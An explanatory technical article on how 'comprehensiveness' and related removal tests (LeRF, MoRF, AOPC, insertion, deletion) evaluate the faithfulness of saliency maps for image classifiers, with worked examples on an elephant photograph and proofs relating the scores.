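# Comprehensiveness as a faithfulness test for saliency maps: removing the least salient pixels

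## What does "comprehensiveness" mean when an explanation is a map of pixels?

A saliency map explains a single prediction by an image classifier. It scores each pixel of the input image by how much that pixel contributed to the prediction, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over the picture. Comprehensiveness is a test of such maps. In the version discussed here, an evaluator removes pixels from the image, starting with the lowest-scored ones, and measures how far the model's prediction falls. A small fall is a good result for the map. The word also has an older meaning from research on text, where the evaluator removes the most important parts and a large fall is good. Both meanings appear in print under the same abbreviation, and anyone who confuses them will rank good maps as bad ones.

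The lowest-first meaning comes from Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* ("the SaCo paper", after the metric it introduces). For an image $x$ with $H \times W$ pixels and a predicted class $\hat{y}$, they write the map as $M(x, \hat{y})$, a list of $HW$ numbers. Methods for producing these numbers differ a lot. Gradient-based methods use the model's gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes. Attribution-based methods pass the class score backwards through the network to the input. Attention-based methods start from the weights a transformer uses to combine pieces of its input.

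Wu and colleagues study Vision Transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process the patches as a sequence. The explanation method therefore scores patches first, then interpolates the scores to pixels. A common setup divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Many "pixel" tests on these networks remove whole patches.

A heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Plausibility is agreement with what people find reasonable. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "elephant" because of the savannah grass around the animal. A map that highlights the grass would be faithful,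 even though it looks like a mistake. A map that highlights the elephant would be plausible but unfaithful, and a developer who trusted it would not learn that the classifier relies on the grass.

Faithfulness also depends on which model the map is meant to explain. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) treats it as a joint property of an explanation and a model, and measures it separately from agreement with a user-chosen target explanation. A reader can judge only a map's plausibility by looking at it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues in which saliency methods could be insensitive to the model's parameters or to the labels.

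Removal tests get around this by checking whether the model's prediction changes when a region is removed, as it should if the region matters to the prediction. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an elephant with sky in the background, where the elephant's body falls in the top tenth of the scores and the sky in the bottom tenth. Suppose the classifier gives "elephant" a probability of 0.90. If the map is right, overwriting the sky should barely change that probability, while overwriting the body should lower it sharply.

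Evaluators usually remove pixels cumulatively, a tenth of the image at a time, until none are left. Starting with the highest-scoring pixels is called *most relevant first* (MoRF), and starting with the lowest-scoring is called *least relevant first* (LeRF). According to *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026), a good map should produce rapid degradation in MoRF order and gradual degradation in LeRF order. "Removing" a pixel means overwriting it, for example with black, a mean colour or a blur, because the network still needs a full image as input.

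### The original definitions, from text

The word comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models. Its explanations are *rationales*, snippets of the input text that support the output. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

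$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with the rationale taken out, and $m(r)_j$ is the probability when the model receives the rationale alone. Both quantities are falls in probability. High comprehensiveness is good, because the model ought to lose confidence once its supporting evidence has gone. Low sufficiency is good, because the evidence alone ought to carry the prediction. The second name is awkward in its own right: a rationale that is perfectly sufficient has a sufficiency score of about zero.

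The same scores can be computed for the elephant photograph instead of a text. Suppose the rationale is the elephant's pixels, and the probability of the predicted class drops from 0.90 to 0.10 without them and to 0.85 with only them. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good. Either score can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the rationale was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale really was the reason for the prediction.

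Many explanation methods score every word instead of picking out a snippet, much as saliency maps score every pixel. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as the rationale and average the results. They credit the idea to Samek and colleagues, who ranked regions of an image by importance and measured how the output changed as they removed the regions. The averaged measure therefore came from work on images, before the term "comprehensiveness" was applied to them.

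Their results on film reviews, from a model built on the 2018 language model BERT, show why plausibility needs to be measured separately. Word scores from the model's attention weights agreed with human annotations fairly well, at 0.417 on a scale where random scores got 0.259. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's responses on altered inputs, scored only 0.280. Yet removing LIME's top words changed the prediction more, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. At least by this measure, LIME's scores had more to do with the model's output, even though they matched human judgment less well.

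Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This could happen with a photograph of two elephants if either animal is enough for the classifier. A map that marks one whole elephant does well on sufficiency, because that elephant alone sustains the prediction, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the other elephant remains when the marked one is removed. A map that marks only the two heads could do the reverse, if the classifier fails without the heads but the heads alone are not quite enough. It therefore matters which of the two measures a paper reports.

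### The same word in the SaCo paper

Comprehensiveness is one of four existing metrics that Wu and colleagues compare with their new one. They cite ERASER for it but describe it as measuring whether pixels with lower salience are "dispensable for the model's prediction". They cumulatively remove the least important 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the pixels, and a lower score indicates a better explanation. The main text gives no equation, but the score must be the drop in the model's probability rather than the probability that remains, because a good map leaves the probability of "elephant" high after the sky is removed.

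This definition reverses ERASER's in two ways, since the evaluator removes the unimportant parts instead of the important ones, and a lower score is better. In the elephant photograph, removing everything except the animal lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85. That step contributes 0.05 to the SaCo paper's Comprehensiveness, which is an excellent result. A reader using ERASER's definition would conclude from the 0.05 that the highlighted pixels hardly influenced the model. This mistake is easy to make because both papers use the abbreviation "Comp.", which DeYoung and colleagues mark with an upward arrow in their results table and Wu and colleagues mark with a downward one.

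Removing the least salient pixels is the same operation as keeping the most salient ones, so the SaCo paper's Comprehensiveness is an averaged form of ERASER's *sufficiency*. The reason for the swap is unclear, as the main text does not comment on it. It may come from how DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness, which is by asking whether all the features needed for the prediction were selected. If they were, the remaining features should be dispensable, and removing them is a natural way to check. On that reading, the word fits the SaCo paper's test quite well, but the test still does not match the formula in the paper that Wu and colleagues cite.

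From here on, *pixel comprehensiveness* means the SaCo paper's metric, where low is good. *Rationale comprehensiveness* and *rationale sufficiency* mean ERASER's two measures.

The SaCo paper has a second naming problem, in its description of another of the four metrics, the log-odds score. Wu and colleagues write that it evaluates whether the pixels considered important are "enough to sustain the model's prediction". That is a question about sufficiency, and the way to answer it is to keep the important pixels and discard the rest. Their procedure eliminates the top 0%, 10%, up to 100% of pixels, which in ERASER's terms is a test of comprehensiveness. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) gives the formula for the log-odds score on $N$ test examples:

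$$\text{LOdds}(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^k)}{p(\hat{y} \mid x_i)}$$

where $\tilde{x}_i^k$ is example $i$ with its top-scored $k$% masked. If masking the elephant takes the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, the score is $\log(0.10/0.90)$, about −2.2, and a lower value is better because it records a bigger collapse. Nothing in this calculation bears on whether the elephant would have been enough by itself. So in one list of metrics, the test with the comprehensiveness name measures sufficiency, and the test with the sufficiency description measures comprehensiveness.

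### Other names for the same tests

Many papers use neither word and name the test after the order of removal or the kind of pixel removed. Whether a high or low score is good then depends on the measure, because a small fall in the prediction is the same result as a large remainder. Some papers report the fall, and others report what remains, usually as the area under a curve of probability or accuracy.

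| Name | What the evaluator removes | Number reported | Good direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comprehensiveness | Lowest-scored pixels first | Fall | Low |
| Rationale sufficiency | Everything outside the rationale | Fall | Low |
| LeRF | Lowest-scored pixels first | Fall or remainder | Low fall, high remainder |
| Least important feature (LIF) | Lowest-scored patches first | Remainder | High |
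| Negative perturbation | Lowest-scored pixels first | Remainder | High |
| Rationale comprehensiveness | The rationale | Fall | High |
| MoRF | Highest-scored pixels first | Fall or remainder | High fall, low remainder |
| Most important feature (MIF) | Highest-scored patches first | Remainder | Low |
| Positive perturbation | Highest-scored pixels first | Remainder | Low |
| Deletion (usual sense) | Highest-scored pixels first | Remainder | Low |

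MoRF and LeRF are well established in recent vision papers. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses them for satellite and aerial images, *H-Sets* (2026) for image classifiers, and *MambaLIFT* (2026) for a newer family of vision networks. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same two orders to blurred patches. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses the positive and negative names, as does *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), which takes them from a 2021 paper by Chefer and colleagues.

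*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) uses LIF and MIF, masking the 196 patches of an image one at a time. On the ImageNet photographs, the paper's own method scored 0.548 when the least important patches went first (LIF) and 0.165 when the most important went first (MIF). Pixel comprehensiveness uses the same removal order as LIF, but for LIF a higher score is better.

In work on images, "comprehensiveness" usually has ERASER's meaning. In *Learning by Self-Explaining*, Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) scored image classifiers with both of ERASER's measures, counting high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency as better. They describe sufficiency as measuring the impact of unimportant features, almost exactly as the SaCo paper describes Comprehensiveness. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke,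 2025) also uses ERASER's definitions, but only for its text tasks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses "sufficiency" in another sense, for a method that looks for a small set of pixels that preserves the model's internal representation of the image.

The closest current equivalent of pixel comprehensiveness is probably the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) in LeRF order. AOPC is the average fall in the model's output over the removal steps, and many papers use "AOPC" alone for the MoRF version. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that process documents, computes AOPC in MoRF, LeRF and random order.

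Papers don't all use "deletion" to mean the same thing. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses it in the usual sense of removing the most salient pixels first. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) uses "deletion curves" for highest-first, lowest-first and random removal. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) reserves "deletion check" for removing important parts and uses "preservation check" for the share of images whose predicted class stays the same when the least important parts are removed first. *COMIX* (2025) measures an "average drop" after removing the lowest-scored half of the pixels, which is equivalent to a single step of the cumulative test.

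Scores that combine the two orders need the same care with signs. *MambaLIFT* subtracts the MoRF area from the LeRF area because its areas measure what remains. When *Visualizing Uncertainty* uses AOPC, which measures the fall, it subtracts the LeRF value from the MoRF value. Both papers therefore give a good map a positive score.

To tell what a paper means by "comprehensiveness", a reader can check which pixels are removed first and whether the score measures how far the model's output falls or how much of it remains. A citation to ERASER doesn't settle the question, since papers with opposite definitions cite it. An arrow beside "Comp." is a better clue. An up arrow suggests ERASER's meaning, and a down arrow suggests the SaCo paper's. But even the stated direction can be wrong. The supplement to *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* says that a good map should maintain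 the model's accuracy under negative perturbation, but then says that a lower area under the curve is better. By its own description, higher should be better. Imagining the procedure applied to the elephant photograph with a perfect map is enough to catch this kind of mistake.

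## How is the score calculated?

Wu and colleagues describe pixel comprehensiveness only in words, but two formulas for related measures fill most of the gaps. One is their own definition of a change in prediction, which is the original probability minus the probability after removal. The other is the average that DeYoung and colleagues take over several amounts of removed text. Put together with the description, they give this procedure for one image:

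1. Run the model on the intact image and note the predicted class and its probability. Track that class from here on, even if another class later overtakes it.
2. Compute the saliency map for that class and sort the pixels from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Overwrite the lowest-scored 10% of the pixels with the replacement value.
4. Run the model on the altered image, and subtract the new probability of the original class from the old one.
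5. Do the same for the lowest 20%, 30% and so on, until the whole image is gone.
6. Average the falls over all the steps, counting the step at 0% as a fall of zero.

The evaluator then averages the result over many images. For a single image $x$ with predicted class $\hat{y}$, the score is

$$\text{PC}(x) = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \left[\, p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x^{-k}) \,\right], \qquad K = \{0, 10, \dots, 100\}$$

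where $x^{-k}$ is the image with its lowest-scored $k$% overwritten, and $|K|$ is 11. Whether Wu and colleagues divide by 11 or by 10 is a guess. DeYoung and colleagues include the step at which nothing is removed, and Wu and colleagues list 0% among their steps, so 11 seems more likely. Dividing by 10 would raise every score by a tenth and leave the order of the maps unchanged.

Wu and colleagues replace removed pixels with the image's mean value in their own metric, SaCo, and presumably do the same for comprehensiveness. Scoring each map takes ten extra runs of the model, or half a million runs for the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Removing one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs for a single image of 224 by 224 pixels, so evaluators remove many pixels at each step.

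### A four-patch example

Suppose the elephant photograph consists of four equal patches, and the model adds up their contributions. With all four patches overwritten, the model gives "elephant" a probability of 0.05. The head adds 0.50, the body 0.30 and the grass 0.10, while the sky subtracts 0.05. The intact photograph therefore gets 0.90.

A correct map ranks the head highest, then the body, the grass and the sky. The evaluator overwrites the sky first, and the probability rises to 0.95, which counts as a fall of −0.05. The probability then drops to 0.85 when the evaluator also overwrites the grass, to 0.55 after the body and to 0.05 after the head. With a reversed map, the evaluator starts with the head and finishes with the sky. For a random map, the table gives the average over all 24 possible orders.

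| Patches removed | Fall, correct ranking | Fall, reversed ranking | Fall, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.638 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Average** | **0.24** | **0.61** | **0.425** |

The best attainable score is 0.24, not zero, because the test eventually removes the elephant. The last step adds 0.85 ÷ 5 = 0.17 to every map's score, since every map ends with the same blank image. The step with nothing removed adds zero to every score. Differences between maps' scores therefore come only from the three steps in between.

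A score of 0.24 is hard to interpret without a reference point. DeYoung and colleagues supply one for text by scoring random rankings on the same model and averaging ten runs. In the example, the random score is 0.425, half of the total fall of 0.85, because removing a random half of the patches removes half of the evidence on average.

A single step can be negative, as in the sky example, and so can the whole score if enough of the background counts against the class. Because a probability can't fall below 0, an image's score can't exceed its original probability. If the model gives "elephant" a probability of 0.30 for a photograph, that photograph can't score above 0.30, however bad the map is. An average over images therefore partly reflects the model's original confidence, so the safest comparisons are between maps of the same images and the same model.

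Real networks do not simply add up the contributions of patches. The correct ranking is the best one at every step in the additive model, but when patches interact, the best single patch to keep might not belong to the best pair, and then no ranking is best at every step. The random score can also be far from the halfway point. For one photograph of a bird, Wu and colleagues found that removing 30% of the pixels, even in random order, lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9. A drop of that size at eight of the eleven steps would give a random map a score of about 0.65 or more, whereas the additive model predicts at most 0.5.

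### Relation to sufficiency and insertion

Pixel comprehensiveness equals rationale sufficiency averaged over thresholds when both use the same steps and the same replacement value. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) writes the reduced input in the sufficiency formula as $\text{Replace}_s(x)$, which keeps a share $s$ of the input and overwrites the rest. If the kept share is the top of the map, setting $s = 1 - k/100$ turns this formula into the bracket in the formula for pixel comprehensiveness. In the example, keeping the top 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches gives falls of 0.85, 0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and 0, which is the column for the correct ranking read from the bottom up.

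However, published sufficiency scores rarely use the same steps. Hase and colleagues keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and DeYoung and colleagues use the same thresholds plus 1%. Neither keeps more than half of the input at any step. In the elephant photograph, keeping only one patch and then two would give the correct ranking a score of 0.20 instead of 0.24. A saliency map fixes a single order for all the steps, but some of the methods that Hase and colleagues test search for a separate set of words at each threshold, so the words kept at 5% may not be among those kept at 10%.

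The other equivalent is the insertion test. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced it together with the deletion test. The evaluator starts from an empty or blurred canvas, reveals the pixels from the highest-scored down, and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels revealed. A high curve is good. The images along the way are the same ones that pixel comprehensiveness uses, in the opposite order, so

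$$\text{PC}(x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - \text{mean height of the insertion curve}$$

For the correct ranking of the elephant photograph, the curve passes through 0.05, 0.55, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.90. Its mean height is 0.66, so the score is again 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24. For the reversed ranking, the mean height is 0.29 and the score is 0.61.

The original probability does not depend on the map, so two maps of the same image differ by the same amount on insertion and pixel comprehensiveness, but the map with the higher insertion score has the lower comprehensiveness score. Insertion results, which are published more often, can therefore be used in place of pixel comprehensiveness results to compare maps. For example, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores of 0.546 for RISE and 0.233 for random maps in one set of results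 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. With the same steps and canvas, RISE would score 0.313 lower than random maps on pixel comprehensiveness, where lower is better.

The condition that most often fails is that both scores use the same canvas. Petsiuk and colleagues reveal pixels on a blurred copy of the image in the insertion test, partly because this gave higher scores for every method they compared, but overwrite pixels with a constant value in the deletion test. An insertion score from a blurred canvas can't be converted to a pixel comprehensiveness score that uses the image's mean value. The method of computing the area also matters a little. The trapezoidal rule, a standard way to find the area under a curve, gives the two end points half weight. With it, the area for the correct ranking would be 0.706 instead of 0.66, and subtracting that from 0.90 gives 0.19. The difference shrinks as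 the steps get finer.

Objections to insertion also apply to pixel comprehensiveness. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because deletion begins near the original image, while insertion begins with a canvas that looks nothing like it. According to *Look at the Variance!*, the first pixels revealed largely determine the insertion score. Pixel comprehensiveness removes these pixels last, so a map's score depends heavily on how the model responds to a few salient patches surrounded by filler.

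### Choices that change the number

Two evaluators can follow the procedure above and still get different scores for the same map. The table shows how some common variants affect the score for the elephant photograph.

| Variant | Correct ranking | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Remove 0, 2 and 4 patches | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Remove 1, 2 and 3 patches | 0.12 | 0.73 |
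| All five steps, logarithmic scale | 0.68 | No finite value |

Larger steps bring the two rankings closer together, because the blank image at the end then makes up more of the average. Leaving out both ends moves them further apart. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) measures the area only between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) still uses that range. Other studies stop much earlier. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions insertion and deletion tests that end after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. An insertion test that ends at 3.6% uses only images missing more than 96% of their pixels.

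Wu and colleagues do not report how step size affects pixel comprehensiveness, but they do report how the number of groups affects SaCo, a test that removes one group of pixels at a time and restores it before removing the next. An explanation method called ATTCAT ranked sixth of ten on ImageNet with 5 groups per image and second with 20. SaCo uses the sizes of the salience scores as well as their order, so it may be more sensitive to grouping than a cumulative test like pixel comprehensiveness, though grouping probably affects that test too.

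Steps need not remove equal shares of the image. *Inpainting the Gaps* divides an object into parts, adds up the scores of the pixels in each part, and removes the least important parts until they account for at least a given share of the total importance. The first step could therefore remove most of the picture if a map puts nearly all of its importance on the elephant's head, but only a little if the scores are evenly spread. Large parts also tend to get higher totals than small ones because they contain more pixels.

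The unit of removal raises a similar problem. A tenth of a 196-patch image is 19.6 patches, so an evaluator who removes whole patches has to round. One who first interpolates the scores to pixels, as Wu and colleagues do, will cut through patches. The resolution of the map matters even when the removal procedure stays fixed. *Making Sense of Dependence* used 1,000 ImageNet images to test different grids for computing its method's scores. Finer grids improved the deletion score, and coarser grids improved the insertion score. The paper's explanation is that a spread-out map reveals more secondary information early on. By the equivalence above, pixel comprehensiveness should also favour coarser maps, at least for that method. In models that take both an image and a question, evaluators often remove *tokens*, the units a transformer processes. *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer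 Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (2026) does this for 10,000 visual question answering examples.

The evaluator must also choose what to measure. Many of the papers that run this test under the name "negative perturbation" report accuracy, the share of images whose top class is still right. Accuracy ignores any change that leaves the top class in place. With the correct ranking of the elephant photograph, the probability of "elephant" stays above 0.5 until the last patch is removed, so accuracy stays the same while the probability moves from 0.90 to 0.95, 0.85 and 0.55. A logarithmic scale exaggerates small probabilities. On that scale, the last step supplies about 85% of the correct ranking's score, compared with 71% for plain probabilities. The reversed ranking has no finite score, because the probability is exactly zero when only the sky is left. In theory, a real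 classifier's probabilities don't reach exactly zero, but one tiny value can still dominate the average.

*VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) reports accuracy alongside the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of all the classes have moved from their original values. The divergence can detect changes that pixel comprehensiveness misses. If removing the grass shifted probability from "zebra" to "rhinoceros" and left "elephant" at 0.90, the divergence would rise even though the drop in the probability of "elephant" was zero.

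Object detectors draw boxes around several objects at once, so there is no single class probability to track. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) compares the detection being explained with the closest match on the altered image. The score multiplies the overlap of the two boxes by the similarity of their class probabilities and, where the detector provides one, its score for whether the box contains any object. The paper uses the result to build saliency maps, but an evaluator could also track it in a removal test.

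Even for a plain classifier, the evaluator must decide whether to track the probability of the predicted class or the true one. The two classes are the same for correctly classified images, and some evaluators may prefer to use only those. If the model mistakes an elephant for a rhinoceros, its probability for "elephant" is already low and cannot fall much. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* ran the negative perturbation test, in which a higher area is better, both ways on ImageNet. Its own method scored 54.16 with maps for the predicted class and 55.04 with maps for the true class. LRP, a general relevance method, scored 43.49 both times because its maps hardly depend on the chosen class. The choice of class can therefore change the gap between two methods even when the model and images stay the same.

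Ties in a saliency map are easy to overlook, but they can change the score. Suppose a map of the elephant photograph gives the head and the body a saliency of 1 and the grass and the sky a saliency of 0. Four removal orders fit this map, and they produce scores from 0.24 to 0.31. Ties matter most for methods that make nearly all-or-nothing maps, such as *VISION DIFFMASK*, which draws hard boundaries between the patches it marks as decisive and the rest. Wu and colleagues do not specify a rule for ties. Code that breaks them by position might always start at the top of the picture, which is often sky in outdoor photographs, and so make the map look more faithful than it is. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several runs avoids this.

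Some maps contain negative scores for pixels that count against the class. Sorting by signed score removes these pixels first, whereas sorting by absolute value keeps those with large negative scores longer. The two rules agree on the elephant photograph because the sky's −0.05 is the smallest contribution either way. If a zebra replaces the sky and contributes −0.20, the original probability falls to 0.75. Sorting by signed score then removes the zebra first and gives 0.12, while sorting by absolute value removes the grass first and gives 0.18, although the map is equally correct in both cases.

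*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) describes this effect in practice. Its method gives a zebra negative scores when explaining another class in the same picture. The method clearly outperformed an earlier one, GAE, when the lowest-scored patches were removed first, but the two performed about equally when the highest-scored patches were removed first. The paper attributes the advantage to the early removal of patches that support the rival class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* instead discards negative values while building the map, so a zebra can score no lower than a patch that has no effect.

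*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Meta-Rank, an open-source benchmark for image classifiers that already implements some of these choices. Meta-Rank tests eight saliency methods in both MoRF and LeRF order, on four datasets and six network architectures. It ranks the methods for each combination, then merges the rankings into one leaderboard according to how often each method beats each of the others. Its LeRF test differs from pixel comprehensiveness in measuring the fall in accuracy against the true labels instead of the fall in the predicted class's probability. It leaves out Vision Transformers because most of its saliency methods do not apply to them directly. To reproduce the SaCo paper's test with this benchmark, an evaluator would have to change the score and add the transformer models and the methods that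 explain them.

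## What does it add to tests that remove the most salient pixels?

Most removal tests remove the most salient pixels first (MoRF order). Three of the four older metrics in the SaCo paper work this way: AOPC, the area under the accuracy curve (AUC) and the log-odds score. The fourth, pixel comprehensiveness, removes the least salient pixels first (LeRF order). Adding it to a MoRF test is worthwhile only when patches interact in the model or when the removal itself disturbs the prediction, because only then does LeRF order reveal mistakes that MoRF order misses.

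### What the MoRF tests measure

The three MoRF metrics use the same altered images and differ in what the evaluator records. AOPC goes back to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), by Samek and colleagues. In the notation used so far,

$$\text{AOPC}(x) = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[\, p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)}) \,\right]$$

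where $x_{\text{MoRF}}^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps of removal from the top, and $L$ is the number of steps. Apart from the order, this is the formula for pixel comprehensiveness.

Wu and colleagues compute the AUC from the share of images that the model still classifies correctly at each step. Other papers track the model's output instead of its accuracy. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) does this under the name *pixel-flipping*. The log-odds score is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Lower is better on all three measures.

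The three measures can disagree even though they use the same removal order. Suppose one map of the elephant photograph lowers the probability of "elephant" from 0.90 to 0.02 at some step, and another lowers it to 0.002. The falls are 0.88 and 0.898, so AOPC hardly distinguishes the maps. Accuracy is the same for both if another class has overtaken "elephant" in each case. The log probability falls by 3.8 and 6.1, a large gap that comes entirely from differences in a probability that is already near zero.

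All three metrics test whether the prediction needs the top pixels, while pixel comprehensiveness tests whether it can do without the bottom ones. In MoRF order, the model often loses most of its confidence early, so the ranking of the remaining pixels has little effect on the score. In the SaCo paper's bird photograph, removing the top 30% of the pixels eliminated nearly all of the model's confidence, whether the ranking was random or came from an explanation method. The order of the other 70% had almost no effect on AOPC. A map could therefore rank the sky above the elephant's legs with little effect on its score, provided that the head and trunk came first. LeRF order removes the legs and the sky while the head is still in place, so their ranking can still affect the score.

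### When both orders give the same verdict

If each patch contributes a fixed amount to the prediction, whatever else is in the image, the LeRF order adds nothing. The proof is short. Let the $n$ patches contribute $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$, from the most salient to the least, and let $T$ be the total fall from the intact image to the blank one, so that $T = c_1 + \dots + c_n$. Removing the $k$ lowest-ranked patches lowers the prediction by the last $k$ contributions. Removing the $n-k$ highest-ranked patches lowers it by all the others. Between them, the two removals cover every patch exactly once:

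$$\text{Fall}_{\text{LeRF}}(k) + \text{Fall}_{\text{MoRF}}(n-k) = T$$

As $k$ runs from 0 to $n$, so does $n-k$. Averaging over the $n+1$ steps gives

$$\text{PC} + \text{AOPC} = T$$

The total fall is the same for every map of the image. A map that scores 0.1 higher than another on AOPC must therefore score 0.1 lower on pixel comprehensiveness, so it does better by the same margin on both tests. In the additive elephant photograph, the correct ranking scores 0.24 and 0.61, which add up to 0.85. The identity holds only if both tests use the same steps and filler and continue until the image is blank, so it does not cover an AOPC that stops after the first few steps.

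In an additive model, the LeRF and MoRF areas would have the same sum for every map, and some real results come close to this. *MambaLIFT*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, tested eight kinds of map on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two sizes of a vision network called VMamba. It reported the area under each curve of the class *logit*, the network's raw score before conversion to probabilities. On the smaller network, VMamba-T, the sums lie between 10.79 and 10.98, even though the MoRF areas alone range from 3.37 to 5.47, and both removal orders rank all eight maps identically. On the larger network, VMamba-B, the sums range from 11.51 to 12.05, and two pairs of neighbouring maps swap places between the two rankings. Near-constant sums do not prove that the networks are additive, because interactions of opposite kinds can cancel out over 1,000 images. But on VMamba-T, at least, the LeRF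 test added very little to the MoRF test.

Agreement was weaker in the SaCo paper, which used probabilities and accuracy. Wu and colleagues ranked individual images by each of the four older metrics, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.48, where 1 means full agreement. That average includes both pairs of MoRF metrics and pairs that remove pixels in opposite orders, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

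The scale of measurement may explain part of the contrast. For example, an elephant's head and body might each add 4 to the logit of "elephant" in a two-class model. If a blank image has a logit of −2, the probability is 0.12 with neither patch, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both, so either patch is nearly enough. If the blank image has a logit of −6, the probabilities are 0.002, 0.12 and 0.88, so both patches are needed for a high probability. In both cases the patches' effects are additive in the logit but not in the probability, so an evaluator who measures probabilities can get conflicting results from the two orders.

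### When they disagree

Suppose two models each take four patches as input, two of the object and two of the background. Both give the correct class a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. One model gives 0.9 when at least one object patch is present, while the other needs both. Map A ranks one object patch first and the other last, with the background patches in between. Map B ranks both object patches first, which is correct for both models. The random scores are averages over all possible patch orders.

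| Model | Map | Pixel comprehensiveness (low is good) | AOPC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either object patch suffices | A | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| | B | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| | Random | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Model needs both | A | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| | B | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| | Random | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When either object patch is enough, the LeRF test gives both maps the same result. Map A wrongly ranks one object patch last, but removing that patch does not lower the probability while the other remains, so it stays at 0.9 until the last step. The MoRF test reveals the error because, after map A's top patch is removed, the object patch at the bottom of its ranking keeps the probability high.

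When the model needs both patches, the tests switch roles, and only the LeRF test detects map A's neglected patch. If a map ranks an object patch first, the first MoRF step destroys the prediction and the map scores 0.64, wherever it ranks the other object patch. The LeRF test removes map A's neglected patch first, and the probability drops at once. In both models, map A scores better than random on one test and worse than random on the other.

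How far the two scores depart from the additive identity depends on how the patches interact. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) breaks the area under each curve into the effects of single inputs and the joint effects of groups. Adding the areas for the two orders in this form gives a general version of the identity:

$$\text{PC} + \text{AOPC} = T - \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{|u| \geq 2} \text{span}(u)\, d_u$$

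Here $u$ is a group of two or more patches, and $d_u$ is the part of the fall from removing the whole group that its smaller subgroups do not account for. The span is the distance in the ranking between the group's highest and lowest members. If either object patch suffices, removing one causes no fall and removing both causes a fall of 0.8, so $d_u$ is 0.8 for the pair. The pair has a span of 3 in map A and 1 in map B, so the sum is 0.32 for A and 0.64 for B. If both patches are necessary, removing either one or both causes a fall of 0.8, so $d_u$ is −0.8 and the sum is 1.28 for A and 0.96 for B.

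An evaluator with both scores can run this check on real maps. A sum below the total fall suggests that, on balance, patches can substitute for each other, while a sum above it suggests that they work only in combination.

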